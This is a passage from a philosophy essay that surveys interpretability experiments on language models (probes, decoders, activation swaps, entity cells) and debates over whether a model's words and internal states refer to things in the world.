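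The researchers disabled each kind of head in turn by replacing its outputs with averages. Without its main concept heads, Llama-2-7b got worse at translating words and giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy strings of random tokens. Without its main token heads, it failed to copy random tokens but could still translate. When they disabled 32 token heads and had the model copy a sentence by Nabokov, it paraphrased the sentence, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and dropping "not without pleasure". Two other models behaved similarly, but the results of disabling token heads were less clear in a fourth, Pythia-6.9b.

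In another experiment, Feucht and colleagues recorded the output of 80 concept heads while the model was translating the word for "child" from Spanish into Italian. They inserted this output into a run in which the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child".

This result is hard to reconcile with the accidental hypothesis, on which a state reflects only which tokens make up a word. The heads carried over something the Spanish and Chinese words share, which can't be their spelling. A word list could explain this only if it also recorded which words translate one another. But the result doesn't show that what the heads carried stands for children. It could be what Frege called a sense, or the word's place in a network of relations that is similar in many languages.

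The same state can also contain both kinds of information. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) uses the weights of concept heads as a filter on Llama-2-7b's states. Subtracting the filtered vector for "Greece" from the one for "Athens" and adding the one for "China" should give a vector closest to the one for "Beijing". Filtering raised accuracy on such analogies from 47% to 80%. A filter made from token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as turning "dance" into "dancing" by analogy with "code" and "coding".

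Here a single vector supplies both a word's meaning and its written form, much as the name "Giorgione" has two roles at once in Quine's example. That is the only similarity, because the experiment used words after fixed phrases like "She travelled to", not names in quotations or belief reports.

### Spelling and counting letters

If "apple" is a single token, a model never receives its letters and has to learn the spelling indirectly. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained a small model on text in which they had replaced every letter at random. They trained a probe to tell from a token's starting vector whether the token contained a given letter. The probe was right 58.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they used whole words as tokens, its accuracy fell to 50%.

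The random text had no meaning, so the model must have learned the letters from the tokenizer. The order in which a tokenizer merges letters affects which tokens can follow one another, so token sequences contain statistical evidence of the letters in each token. On ordinary English, accuracy rose to 66.7%, partly because words with similar spellings often have related meanings or grammatical roles. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that starting vectors also encode a word's length in characters.

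Later layers add information about a token's spelling. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, found that Llama-3-8B spelled 94% of tokens correctly when given a few examples. Their probes on the starting vectors recovered the first letter more than 80% of the time, but did worse with each later letter. Probes on the upper layers recovered nearly all the letters as the model spelled the word out.

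Models may also encode information about a string without using it in their answers. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was always one, two or three, and most models did little better than chance. Yet for most layers, a probe could read the correct count from the state for the word's last token more than 80% of the time, even when the model went on to answer wrongly. The last layers then shifted probability toward a stock answer, such as "1".

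These were small models released in 2024. Newer ones often count the r's in "strawberry" correctly, though *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that recent models still make mistakes on small variants of the question. But the result shows that a wrong answer about a word's letters is poor evidence that the model has no access to the string. It also shows that some spelling information survives at a word's last token, where the erasure probes could no longer identify the fragments.

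None of these experiments compared a word being used with the same word being mentioned. Datta and colleagues always asked about letters, so we don't know whether the spelling of "apple" is just as easy to read from the model's internal state for the word when the sentence is about someone eating one. If it is, the state may be much the same in both contexts, and the difference between use and mention would depend on which information later layers take from it.

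Researchers could test this by disabling token heads while a model continues two kinds of text. One might describe a cook who peeled an apple, and the other a teacher who wrote the word "apple" on the board. If the model separates mention from use in this way, it should start to say that the teacher wrote "fruit" or "pear", but still describe the cook accurately.

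## Reading internal states and swapping them

Researchers can train a probe to read a property off a model's internal state, use a decoder to describe the state in words, or swap the state for another and see how the output changes. A swap gives the strongest evidence, because it tests whether the model uses what the state contains.

### What a probe may add

If a probe predicts a property well, the states it reads carry information about that property. As Millière and Buckner point out, this is only a correlation, and the model may never use the information.

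The probe may also do part of the task itself. Suppose a state records the numbers 17 and 25 but not their sum. With enough training examples, a flexible probe could learn to add them and answer "42", although the model never added them. Simple probes are less likely to do this. Researchers can test for the problem by training the same probe on random labels. If it learns those just as easily, its high score on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

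In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) argue that a readout supplied by a researcher belongs to the measuring instrument, not to the system. If a probe labels a vector "Samuel Clemens", that label comes from the researcher. We would need other evidence that the model's later layers use the vector to represent Clemens.

Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, show that a probe can easily mislead us about names. They collected 601 pairs of names for the same person, such as a usual name and a pseudonym, and asked models whether both names belonged to one person. The names were in either the Latin alphabet or Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. When asked in Marathi, the model Qwen2.5-7B recognized 35.1% of the matching pairs in Latin script but only 8.5% in Devanagari. It almost never matched the names of two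 different people.

Gopal and colleagues then trained a probe on the model's states for the Latin names and tested it on the Devanagari ones. It scored 92.5%, averaged over matching and non-matching pairs, so the states seemed to encode who the people were even though the model could not answer correctly. But a simple program that compared only the spelling of the two names scored 93.3%. When the researchers chose non-matching pairs with more similar names, the program's score fell to 79.6% and the probe's only to 90.8%. The probe had therefore picked up more than the spelling features the program compared, though it may have relied on subtler ones or on how familiar the names were.

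The model's bias towards "no" also explained much of the gap between the probe and the model. Adding a single constant in favour of "yes" raised the model's score from 52.5% to 87.9%.

### Decoders that put states into words

A probe can only detect a property that someone thought of in advance. Decoders avoid this limit by producing words. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), uses the same kind of directions as Murphy and Brostow's experiment. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by how much a state makes the model likely to produce that token now or later, on average across many texts. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list for its middle layers includes "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The basic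 method covers only concepts expressed by a single token.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a decoder that writes whole paragraphs. It consists of two copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an internal state h and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only this description and computes a vector ĥ from it. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The trained decoders recovered 60 to 80% of the variation among states.

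This score does not require the description to be true. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. The rate of such false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. Claims about a text's general topic were more reliable than claims about its details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true.

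Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check these claims against the text the model was reading, but they had no such record for claims about what the model planned or suspected.

A decoder can mislead even when its output is correct. The verbalizer is itself a language model and may have learned that Samuel Clemens wrote as Mark Twain. If it describes the state for "Samuel Clemens" as "the author of *Tom Sawyer*", the connection may come from the verbalizer, and the state may contain only the name. The probe that learned to add had the same problem, but it is worse here because the verbalizer has learned so much more.

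One remedy is to edit a description and see whether the model's output changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 normally followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of its state at the end of the first line, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's state. About half the time, the model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house".

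The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change might only have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference, odd answers became more common. Neither word is a number, so here the description had captured something the model used to choose its answer.

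### What models report about themselves

Asking a model what it is representing would be simpler than reading its internal states, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) explains that early studies of such self-reports measured only whether they were accurate. A model's report can be accurate without any access to its own states, because the model was trained on a great deal of text about systems like itself. After a question about Texas, for example, "I was thinking of Austin" would be a good guess even without that access.

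Gurnee and colleagues made guessing much harder. They told the model that someone might have planted a thought in it and asked what it noticed, while adding the direction for a word, such as "lightning", to its states for the user's message. In most trials the model named the planted word, and only when its answer reached the point of naming the thought. The text did not mention the word, so the model could not have inferred it from what it had read. But the researchers had defined the direction by its tendency to make the model produce that word. A mechanism that carried the word forward until it fit the sentence would give the same result, without the model detecting anything about itself.

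These reports can also miss information that guides the model's behaviour. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped its "Spanish" and "French" directions. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Across eight such passages, the swap changed the reports but hardly affected the continuations. The model must therefore also have carried the information about Spanish in another form, which its reports did not reflect.

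### Replacing Texas with California

A swap is especially informative when the model has to work out for itself what a description stands for. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answered "Austin". It might have identified Texas first, or it might simply have learned that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". The researchers tested this in five steps:

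1. They trained a second network to imitate Haiku's calculations using 30 million components called features, few of which are active at any one time. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them.
2. They traced which features contributed to "Austin". One path led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from these, together with features for capitals, to the answer.
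3. They suppressed each group of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the group for capitals left the Texas group largely unchanged.
4. They ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded the features for California.
5. They went back to the sentence about Dallas, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento".

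The sentence still contained "Dallas" in the last step, so the new answer came from the features for California. Haiku seems to go from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses both routes at once. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. The experiment therefore shows that a model can resolve a description internally, but not how often it does.

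Gurnee and colleagues repeated the idea on a larger scale with the Jacobian lens. For the question about the animal that spins webs, they exchanged a state's coordinates along the directions for "spider" and "ant". Suppose that the two directions are at right angles, and that the state measures 5 along "spider" and 1 along "ant". The swap makes these 1 and 5 and leaves the rest of the vector alone. The general formula is

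h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where V contains the two directions, c the state's coordinates along them, and σ exchanges the coordinates. After the swap, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

The researchers tried this on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed to match the new intermediate step in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers' own directions. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it worked out the number of legs.

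The same swap can also change the answers to several different questions. After the researchers exchanged "France" and "China", the model answered questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. Across four kinds of concept, however, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and badly for number words, so a failed swap for "nine" would be hard to interpret. The model may calculate with small numbers in another part of the vector, or the representation of nine it uses to calculate may not align with the direction for the word "nine".

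Timing can also cause failures. *Before the Word* (2026) summarizes work by Biran and colleagues, who found that models identify the unstated intermediate entity in early layers and take the next step in later ones. They corrected up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong by copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one. In those cases the model had apparently resolved the description, but too late for the remaining layers to use the result.

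### How a swap differs from the substitution test

The experiment with Dallas looks like Quine's substitution test carried out inside a model, but the two differ in every part.

| | Substitution test | Dallas swap |
|---|---|---|
| What changes places | Two expressions for one thing | Parts of the vectors for two different things |
| What stays the same | The rest of the sentence and the facts | The text and the model's parameters |
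| What the researcher checks | Whether the truth value changes | Whether the model's answer changes |

Texas and California are different places, so we should expect the answer to change even if the vector refers in the ordinary way. Replacing "nine" with "four" makes "Nine is greater than five" false, but that doesn't show that the context is opaque. A test closer to Quine's would replace the vector for "Texas" with the vector for "the Lone Star State", another name for Texas.

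Even then, preserving the model's output would not be the same as preserving truth. The truth of a sentence about the capital of Texas depends on Texas, whereas the model's answer depends on its parameters. A model that wrongly gives Houston as the capital might answer "Houston" both before and after a swap with "the Lone Star State". An answer can also stay the same after a swap between vectors for different things. Asked which *country* contains the state containing Dallas, a model should answer "the United States" whether its vector is for Texas or for California. The swap that Lindsey and colleagues count as a success changed the model's completion from a true one to a false one.

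A changed answer may also exaggerate how much a swap has done. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, compared the effect of a transferred vector with the effect of changing the name in the question itself. One question was who developed the program SLIB. Replacing "SLIB" with "JDeveloper" should make "Oracle Corporation", JDeveloper's developer, more likely relative to "Java", its programming language. The researchers recorded how the new name changed the model's states in other questions, about the programming language. They then added that change to the states for the question about the developer, halfway through the layers.

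In small versions of the Qwen and Llama models, this removed 45% and 49% of the error that results from predicting no change. But the transferred vector mainly reproduced a shift that both kinds of question shared, such as a shift towards "Oracle Corporation" whichever fact the question asked for. It did not reliably reproduce the part of the response that depended on the question. A swap could therefore give the expected answer just by making words associated with the new name more likely.

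This result may not hold generally. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Xu (2025), who found that swapping the states a model has for a question's subject had largely the same effect as changing the name in the text. The two studies used different measures, so they don't contradict each other. Still, anyone who runs a swap should also change the text and compare the effects.

### Who has which property, and who believes what

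To answer questions about several people, a model has to track which property belongs to whom. Suppose a text mentions that Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that on simple tasks like this, models add one vector to their states for "Alice" and "France" and another to their states for "Bob" and "Thailand". Millière and Buckner describe these vectors as abstract "binding IDs". Swapping only the binding IDs of "Alice" and "Bob" makes the model answer that Alice lives in Thailand, although its states for the names and countries are otherwise the same.

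*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses this kind of structure to explain why swaps work. If a vector is a sum of parts, each binding an item to a role such as the subject of the sentence, a researcher can replace one part and leave the rest intact. The paper constructs the vector for the new sentence from the difference between the old item and the new one, without running the model on that sentence.

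A similar system tracks beliefs. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash and colleagues, 2025) used stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, for example by filling a cup with coffee, and may not know what the other has done. The model marks each character, object and state by its order in the story, and stores the relevant marks together at the word for the state, such as "coffee". When asked what a character believes is in the cup, the model uses the marks to find the right word. In stories where one character can see the other, the model computes another mark that connects them. It uses this mark to retrieve what the observed character did and update the observer's beliefs.

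A mark like "first character" distinguishes one person from another without describing either. In this respect it resembles a variable, which is Kaplan's model of a term that contributes only its object. Kaplan was discussing sentences, so the comparison applies his idea to internal states. But a variable stands for something only once it has a value, and the marks would work just as well in a story whose characters never existed.

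The records can also get mixed up when a belief conflicts with something the model learned in training. In an example from *Mechanist* (2026), a model has learned that the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey, and the prompt adds that James believes it is in Los Angeles. The model may then answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final is and "New Jersey" when asked what James believes. The paper reports such mistakes in model families including GPT, Gemini and Claude.

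### Two names for one person

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that swaps a model's internal states between two names for the same person, inside or outside belief reports. Gopal and colleagues came closest in their experiment with names in two scripts. For pairs that the model had matched in Latin script but not in Devanagari, they replaced its states for both Devanagari names and the question mark with those from the Latin version. This corrected half of the errors when the questions were in Marathi (12 pairs) and 71% when they were in English (24 pairs), though both samples were small. The model still classified every comparison pair of different people as different.

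This swap exchanged two written forms of the same name, like "Mark Twain" in two alphabets, rather than two names for the same person, like "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens". The researchers also found that much of the improvement came from making the model more likely to answer "yes". Adding the same vector for every pair raised its accuracy on new matching pairs in Marathi from 6.5% to 33.5%. That vector cannot have contained facts about the people in the new pairs.

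There is better evidence that different names can lead a model to the same stored facts. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen2.5-7B for the "entity cells" of 200 well-known people and places, meaning single nodes that respond strongly and consistently to one person or place. When they reversed and tripled the activity of the cell for Barack Obama, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from a score of 1.0 to 0.123, while its recall for Donald Trump barely changed. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed this kind of test.

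Yona and colleagues also activated cells after replacing the name with "X" in questions like "Who is the spouse of X?". They used only questions the model could answer with the name in place. When they activated the original entity's cell, a correct answer was among the model's five most likely continuations 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's cell.

The same cell also ranked first for most spelling variants of "Barack Obama", for acronym variants of the FBI's name and for "Paris" in other languages. This is hard to reconcile with the accidental hypothesis, because the variants are different strings of tokens. It also fits with earlier measurements of how well models group mentions of the same entity and separate mentions of different ones, for which *On Entity Identification in Language Models* reports scores of 0.66 to 0.9. But the tests of name variants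 covered only a few examples, and altering cells had weaker effects in other families of models. Even if the names share a cell, the rest of the vector could record which name the text used, and the model could use that record only when someone's beliefs matter.

A swap like the one for Yuri Gagarin, but between "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens", could test this. (Superman and Clark Kent, the pair in the proof by Wu and colleagues, would be a poor choice, because so much has been written about what Lois Lane believes that a model could have memorized the answers.) Suppose Ann has read that Mark Twain wrote *Tom Sawyer* but has never heard of Samuel Clemens. The plain question is whether Mark Twain wrote the book, and the belief question is whether Ann would agree that Mark Twain wrote it. The researcher would:

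1. Change "Mark Twain" to "Samuel Clemens" in the text of each question and record how far the probability of "Yes" falls. If the model connects the two names, it should fall only for the belief question.
2. Restore the text and swap in just the internal state for "Clemens" at the last token of "Mark Twain", one layer at a time.
3. Repeat the swap with the state for "Charles Dickens", which should lower "Yes" for both questions at any layer where the rest of the model still reads the name from that state.

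Suppose changing the text lowers the probability of "Yes" to the belief question from 0.90 to 0.20. If the swap lowers it to 0.25, it reproduces 0.65 of the 0.70 drop, or 93%, and the state carries most of the wording's effect. Exchanging only parts of the vector, as Gurnee and colleagues did with two coordinates, could then help to show whether the state shifts its reference in belief reports or has two roles at once. Suppose instead that the swap with "Clemens" leaves the probability at 0.88, while the swap with "Dickens" lowers it to 0.15. Then later layers use this state to identify the person, and the model gets the wording from somewhere else. That would support the ordinary hypothesis for the state, even though the name it belongs to is in an opaque position.

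### When a state counts as a representation

Even a clear result would show only how a model uses its states, and philosophers usually ask for more before they call something a representation. Millière and Buckner describe two conditions on which theories have converged. A state must carry information about a thing, and the system must use that information in a way that suits the thing. It must also be possible for the state to be wrong. They credit Harding (2023) with turning these requirements into tests for language models.

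Their example of the last requirement is a frog whose brain responds to flies and sometimes to bees. If the response were about whatever causes it, it would be about flies-or-bees and could never be mistaken. To say that the frog is mistaken about the bee, we need an account of what the response is supposed to detect. Most theories base this account on the history of evolution or learning that selected the response.

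The Texas features in the Dallas experiment do well on the first two conditions. They carried information about which state was in question, since they were active for the sentence about Dallas, while California features were active for the one about Oakland. The model also used them, since replacing them with the California features changed the answer to California's capital. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that such interventions give us a strong reason to say that language models refer "in their own machine-specific sense". That is reasonable if it means that a model has a stable, usable record for each entity, built up from human language. But a record can be stable and usable without being about anything outside the text, as the lookup table with the codes 17a and 17b showed.

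These features also would not amount to a belief that Dallas is in Texas, because the same features might be active when a model reads "Dallas is not in Texas." In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers should try to identify a system's attitudes to whole propositions, such as beliefs and desires, as well as the concepts active in it. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four standards for calling a state a belief. It should be accurate, cohere with the system's other beliefs, work the same way across different topics, and guide what the system does. The Dallas experiment bears mainly on the last standard.

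The experiment also doesn't show that the Texas features can be wrong. The model produced a false sentence after the swap only because researchers had altered its vectors. A better test, modelled on one that Millière and Buckner describe for singular and plural verbs, would start from a mistake the model makes by itself. Suppose it answered "Sacramento" when asked for the capital of the state containing Reno, a city in Nevada near the California border. If the California features were active, and replacing them with the Nevada ones produced "Carson City", the mistake would have come from a vector with the wrong content. If the Nevada features were already active, the model would have gone wrong at a later step.

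Even then, calling a state wrong requires a standard for what it is supposed to track. Quigley and Maynard distinguish what a mechanism contributes to a system's performance now from the reason training retained it, and a swap is evidence only of the current contribution. Pretraining rewards predicting text, which Millière and Buckner consider, on the face of it, unsuitable for giving a state the function of tracking anything outside language. If most of the training text had put Reno in California, the California features would be right as a guide to the text but wrong about Nevada, and the swap would have the same result whether they were supposed to track the text or the place.

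## Causal history as evidence of what a state is about

A swap can't show whether a model's California features are supposed to track a place or only what people wrote about it, because that depends partly on how training produced them. In Kaplan's account, a picture's origin also matters to whom it is of. The words a model prints have a causal history too, and many of the philosophers who think language models can refer argue from that history.

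### How a model's words could inherit their reference

Suppose Luke first hears of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a one-sentence article, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete," and texts the sentence to a friend. His claim is about Peano, but it is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) uses this example to defend externalism, the view that reference depends partly on causal or social history outside the speaker's head. Luke's only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel, so that belief can't be what connects his word with Peano. His word is connected to Peano by a chain of people who used the name before him, leading back to Peano himself. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their trail would refer to nobody, because no such chain leads to it.

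People can refer to things they can't recognize. In an example from Hilary Putnam, someone who can't tell elms from beeches points at an elm and says, "This is a beech." We count that as a mistake, so "beech" refers to beeches even when this person uses it. Putnam argues that this is because ordinary speakers defer to experts who can tell the trees apart.

A model trained on Luke's article could print the same false sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether its "Peano" refers to Peano depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. They lean towards thinking it does, because models converse much as people do. To show that a speaker isolated from the world could still refer, they imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to write sensible messages, most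 of us would accept that he could refer to Peano. But Izzy is a person who can mean something by what he writes, so the example leaves open whether a system without intentions could refer.

Saul Kripke, whose work inspired this account, did require anyone who picks up a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* assumes that models have no intentions and argues that they can refer without them. In Koch's view, the intention matters when a person first learns a name, because it keeps their later use in line with how others have used it. After that, they only have to avoid deciding to use the name for something else. A model can't make such a decision, and its training takes the place of the first intention, since developers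 build it to use words as people used them in the training text.

Other externalists trace the information instead of the name. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) quotes a principle from Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. The idea comes from Gareth Evans, who wanted to explain how a name can change its reference without anyone intending it. Tracing the name and tracing the information can give different answers. If Luke's article had described Gödel's work under Peano's name, Luke's name would come from Peano, but his only information would come from Gödel's work.

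### Whether words need a speaker's intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that Luke can refer to Peano without knowing who Peano was, but argue that words have no meaning unless someone produces them with the right intentions. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is really a baseball bat, and everyone else assumes that is what Sita means. Most people would still judge that Sita said something false, so what she meant must help determine what she said.

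They extend the argument to unambiguous words. Any string of letters could mean something else in another language, and in their view only the speaker's attitudes determine which language is in use. For example, "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English.

The intentions they require are modest. Sita doesn't have to think about meaning, as long as a concept of the animal leads her to say "bat". They deny that models have even this much, partly because a model gives the letters b-a-t the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. But only the starting vector is the same. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a study of BERT in which the vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its senses. In the Dallas experiment, something inside the model that worked like a concept of Texas led it to print "Austin".

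Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that these clusters and features are not concepts, because they don't stand for anything outside the text. But their argument about words would then assume that the internal states don't refer, so it would not be evidence for that claim.

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object to externalism itself. They grant that causal chains may work for names and for some terms like "water", but they ask where the chain for "democracy" would end, and what "here" could refer to when a model prints it. They also hold that people refer and words don't. Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same shapes, and in their internalist view the difference lies in the reader's mind, because the reader suspects Luke meant something.

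They imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. Even if it wrote as fluently as a model trained on Wikipedia, they think it would have no philosophical importance. An externalist can agree that its words refer to nobody, and can explain this by pointing out that nobody ever used the trails to talk about anything. The two models could print exactly the same text, so any difference in what their words refer to must come from their histories.

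Baggio and Murphy deny that either model's words refer, but they see a problem with this. If "Peano" refers to nobody when a model prints it, then "Peano taught in Bologna" is false only under some reader's interpretation, which makes it hard to fact-check models. So they suggest that a model's text can be *about* electrons, just as the same text by a person would be, although the model doesn't refer to them. This allows fact-checking, but only because the text gets its subject matter from how people use the words, which is much of what externalists wanted.

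### Names that nobody had used before

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from the view that a model is a tool for passing on what people wrote, like a library or a photocopier. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to him even if the wind blew the original into a faulty copier, because the copied words descend from the author's. But some of the names models print have no earlier uses to descend from.

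Lederman and Mahowald first extend this view to new sentences. Suppose a program takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", replaces the name with one drawn at random, and prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564." The result is false but meaningful, because its name comes from one human text and the rest from another, and the program reliably turns intelligible sentences into other intelligible sentences. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models do this too, and that a model trained on gibberish would print gibberish. A program that drew every word at random would print words that refer, but any sentence it produced would be an accident and mean nothing as a whole.

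Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models are not sensitive to intelligibility. Like Nissani, they imagine a second community whose texts have the same statistics as ours but very different meanings, so that a model trained on either would end up with the same parameters. But the second community's texts would be just as intelligible to the people who wrote them, so the example shows only that identical models could inherit different meanings, which externalists already accept.

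New names are the harder problem. Lederman and Mahowald describe asking GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for the person and list some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, grew increasingly paranoid and died in the reaction against the Terror. They think the name clearly refers to Robespierre. But presumably nobody had called him that before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses.

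They consider four groups of people whose intentions might have given the name its reference, and find a difficulty with each.

| Whose intentions | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers in training | Models without this training can also follow instructions to some extent |
| The developers | Another team could have built the same model for a different purpose |
| The user who wrote the prompt | A random generator could have produced the same prompt |
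| Readers of the answer | Readers would understand the same words just as well if the wind had written them in sand |

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that it is simpler to suppose that the model itself intends the name to stand for Robespierre. They take this as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

A less ambitious explanation does not require the model to intend anything. When hospital software replaces patients' names with codes, "Patient 14" refers to a particular patient although the software intends nothing. GPT-4 produced the new name "Marion Starlight" along with known facts about Robespierre. If texts about him shaped an internal state that produced both, a causal chain runs from Robespierre through that state to the name, and it does not require anyone to have used the name before. The comparison is imperfect because the software's makers intended the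 codes to stand for patients, while nobody designed GPT-4 to rename people.

On this explanation, we may not be able to tell from the text alone whom the name refers to. Saint-Just and Couthon also belonged to the Committee and died on the guillotine with Robespierre. If the state behind the answer came from texts about Saint-Just, it would be odd to say that the name referred to Robespierre just because "paranoid" suits him better. GPT-4 may also have printed the name before settling on anyone, and chosen a biography to go with it afterwards. To check this, researchers could replace the features for Robespierre with features for Danton just as a model prints the new name. If the biography then became Danton's, the model had probably already settled on Robespierre.

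### From words to internal states

For familiar names, the externalist argument doesn't depend on what happens inside the model, so it leaves open whether the model's internal states are about anything. When a parrot repeats "Napoleon", the sound descends from people's uses of the name, but it doesn't follow that anything in the parrot's brain is about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen limit their main claims to the words a model prints, as does Koch.

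Søgaard uses two examples to show that a model's causal history can be a poor guide to what it understands. In the first, a model has learned nothing from its training text except that a capital letter often follows a full stop. It has the same causal connection to human writing as any other model trained on that text, so if the connection were enough for understanding, this model would understand language. In the second, two models both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one has learned that people slam doors and the other has only associated "door" with "Benny". They had the same training data, so its history gives us no reason to say that the first model understands more.

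Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that an internal state is about a thing only if it carries information about that thing, is used for that information, and has the function of carrying it. The state gets this function through selection. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why animals still have hearts. A state with such a function misrepresents when it fails to carry the information.

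The requirement to carry information is easy to meet. People wrote about Gagarin because of what he did, so a state that reflects their writing carries information about him indirectly. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium depend on similarly indirect links, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out. It is harder to show that states have the function of carrying information about the world, because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text.

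Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer relies on later training. Suppose raters compare two answers and prefer the more accurate one, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make such answers more likely. This favours states that help the model get facts right, so those states gain the function of tracking the facts, even if the model still makes mistakes. Grindrod objects that it would be odd if such a minor stage of training decided whether a model's states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a model performs and whether its states have meaning are separate questions. This is a fair reply, because a small step can still be decisive, as a signature can decide whether a contract is binding.

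A more serious difficulty is that raters reward answers they believe. If they all thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney". We can still say that the function is to track the capital if the raters usually know or check the facts, much as a frog's response can be for catching flies even though it sometimes catches a bee. But this is less convincing for topics that raters know little about, and it gives no direct support for facts that never came up, which may include any about Klushino. Newer training methods often check answers automatically, for example by running a program the model wrote. This removes the raters' opinions, but only for tasks that a computer can check.

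Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that pretraining alone may be enough in some domains. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorizing sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. Its internal states came to encode which squares held the current player's pieces and which held the opponent's. When researchers changed the encoded owner of a piece, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board.

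But the moves and the rules determine the position on the board. A state that tracks the position therefore also tracks a complicated property of the text, and the example doesn't show which of the two it has the function of tracking. Facts about Gagarin are different, because no rule lets a reader calculate his birthplace from the rest of a text. A model can learn his birthplace only because someone wrote it down, and it would learn a false one the same way.

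### Identical models with different histories

Søgaard thinks that any view on which feedback alone lets a model refer leads to an absurd result. Suppose developers pretrain model A and then train a copy, B, on human feedback. A already converses so well that this training changes nothing, so A and B have the same parameters. On such a view, B understands language and A does not. If people then shared both models online and copied the copies, some copies would understand language and others wouldn't, depending only on which model they descended from.

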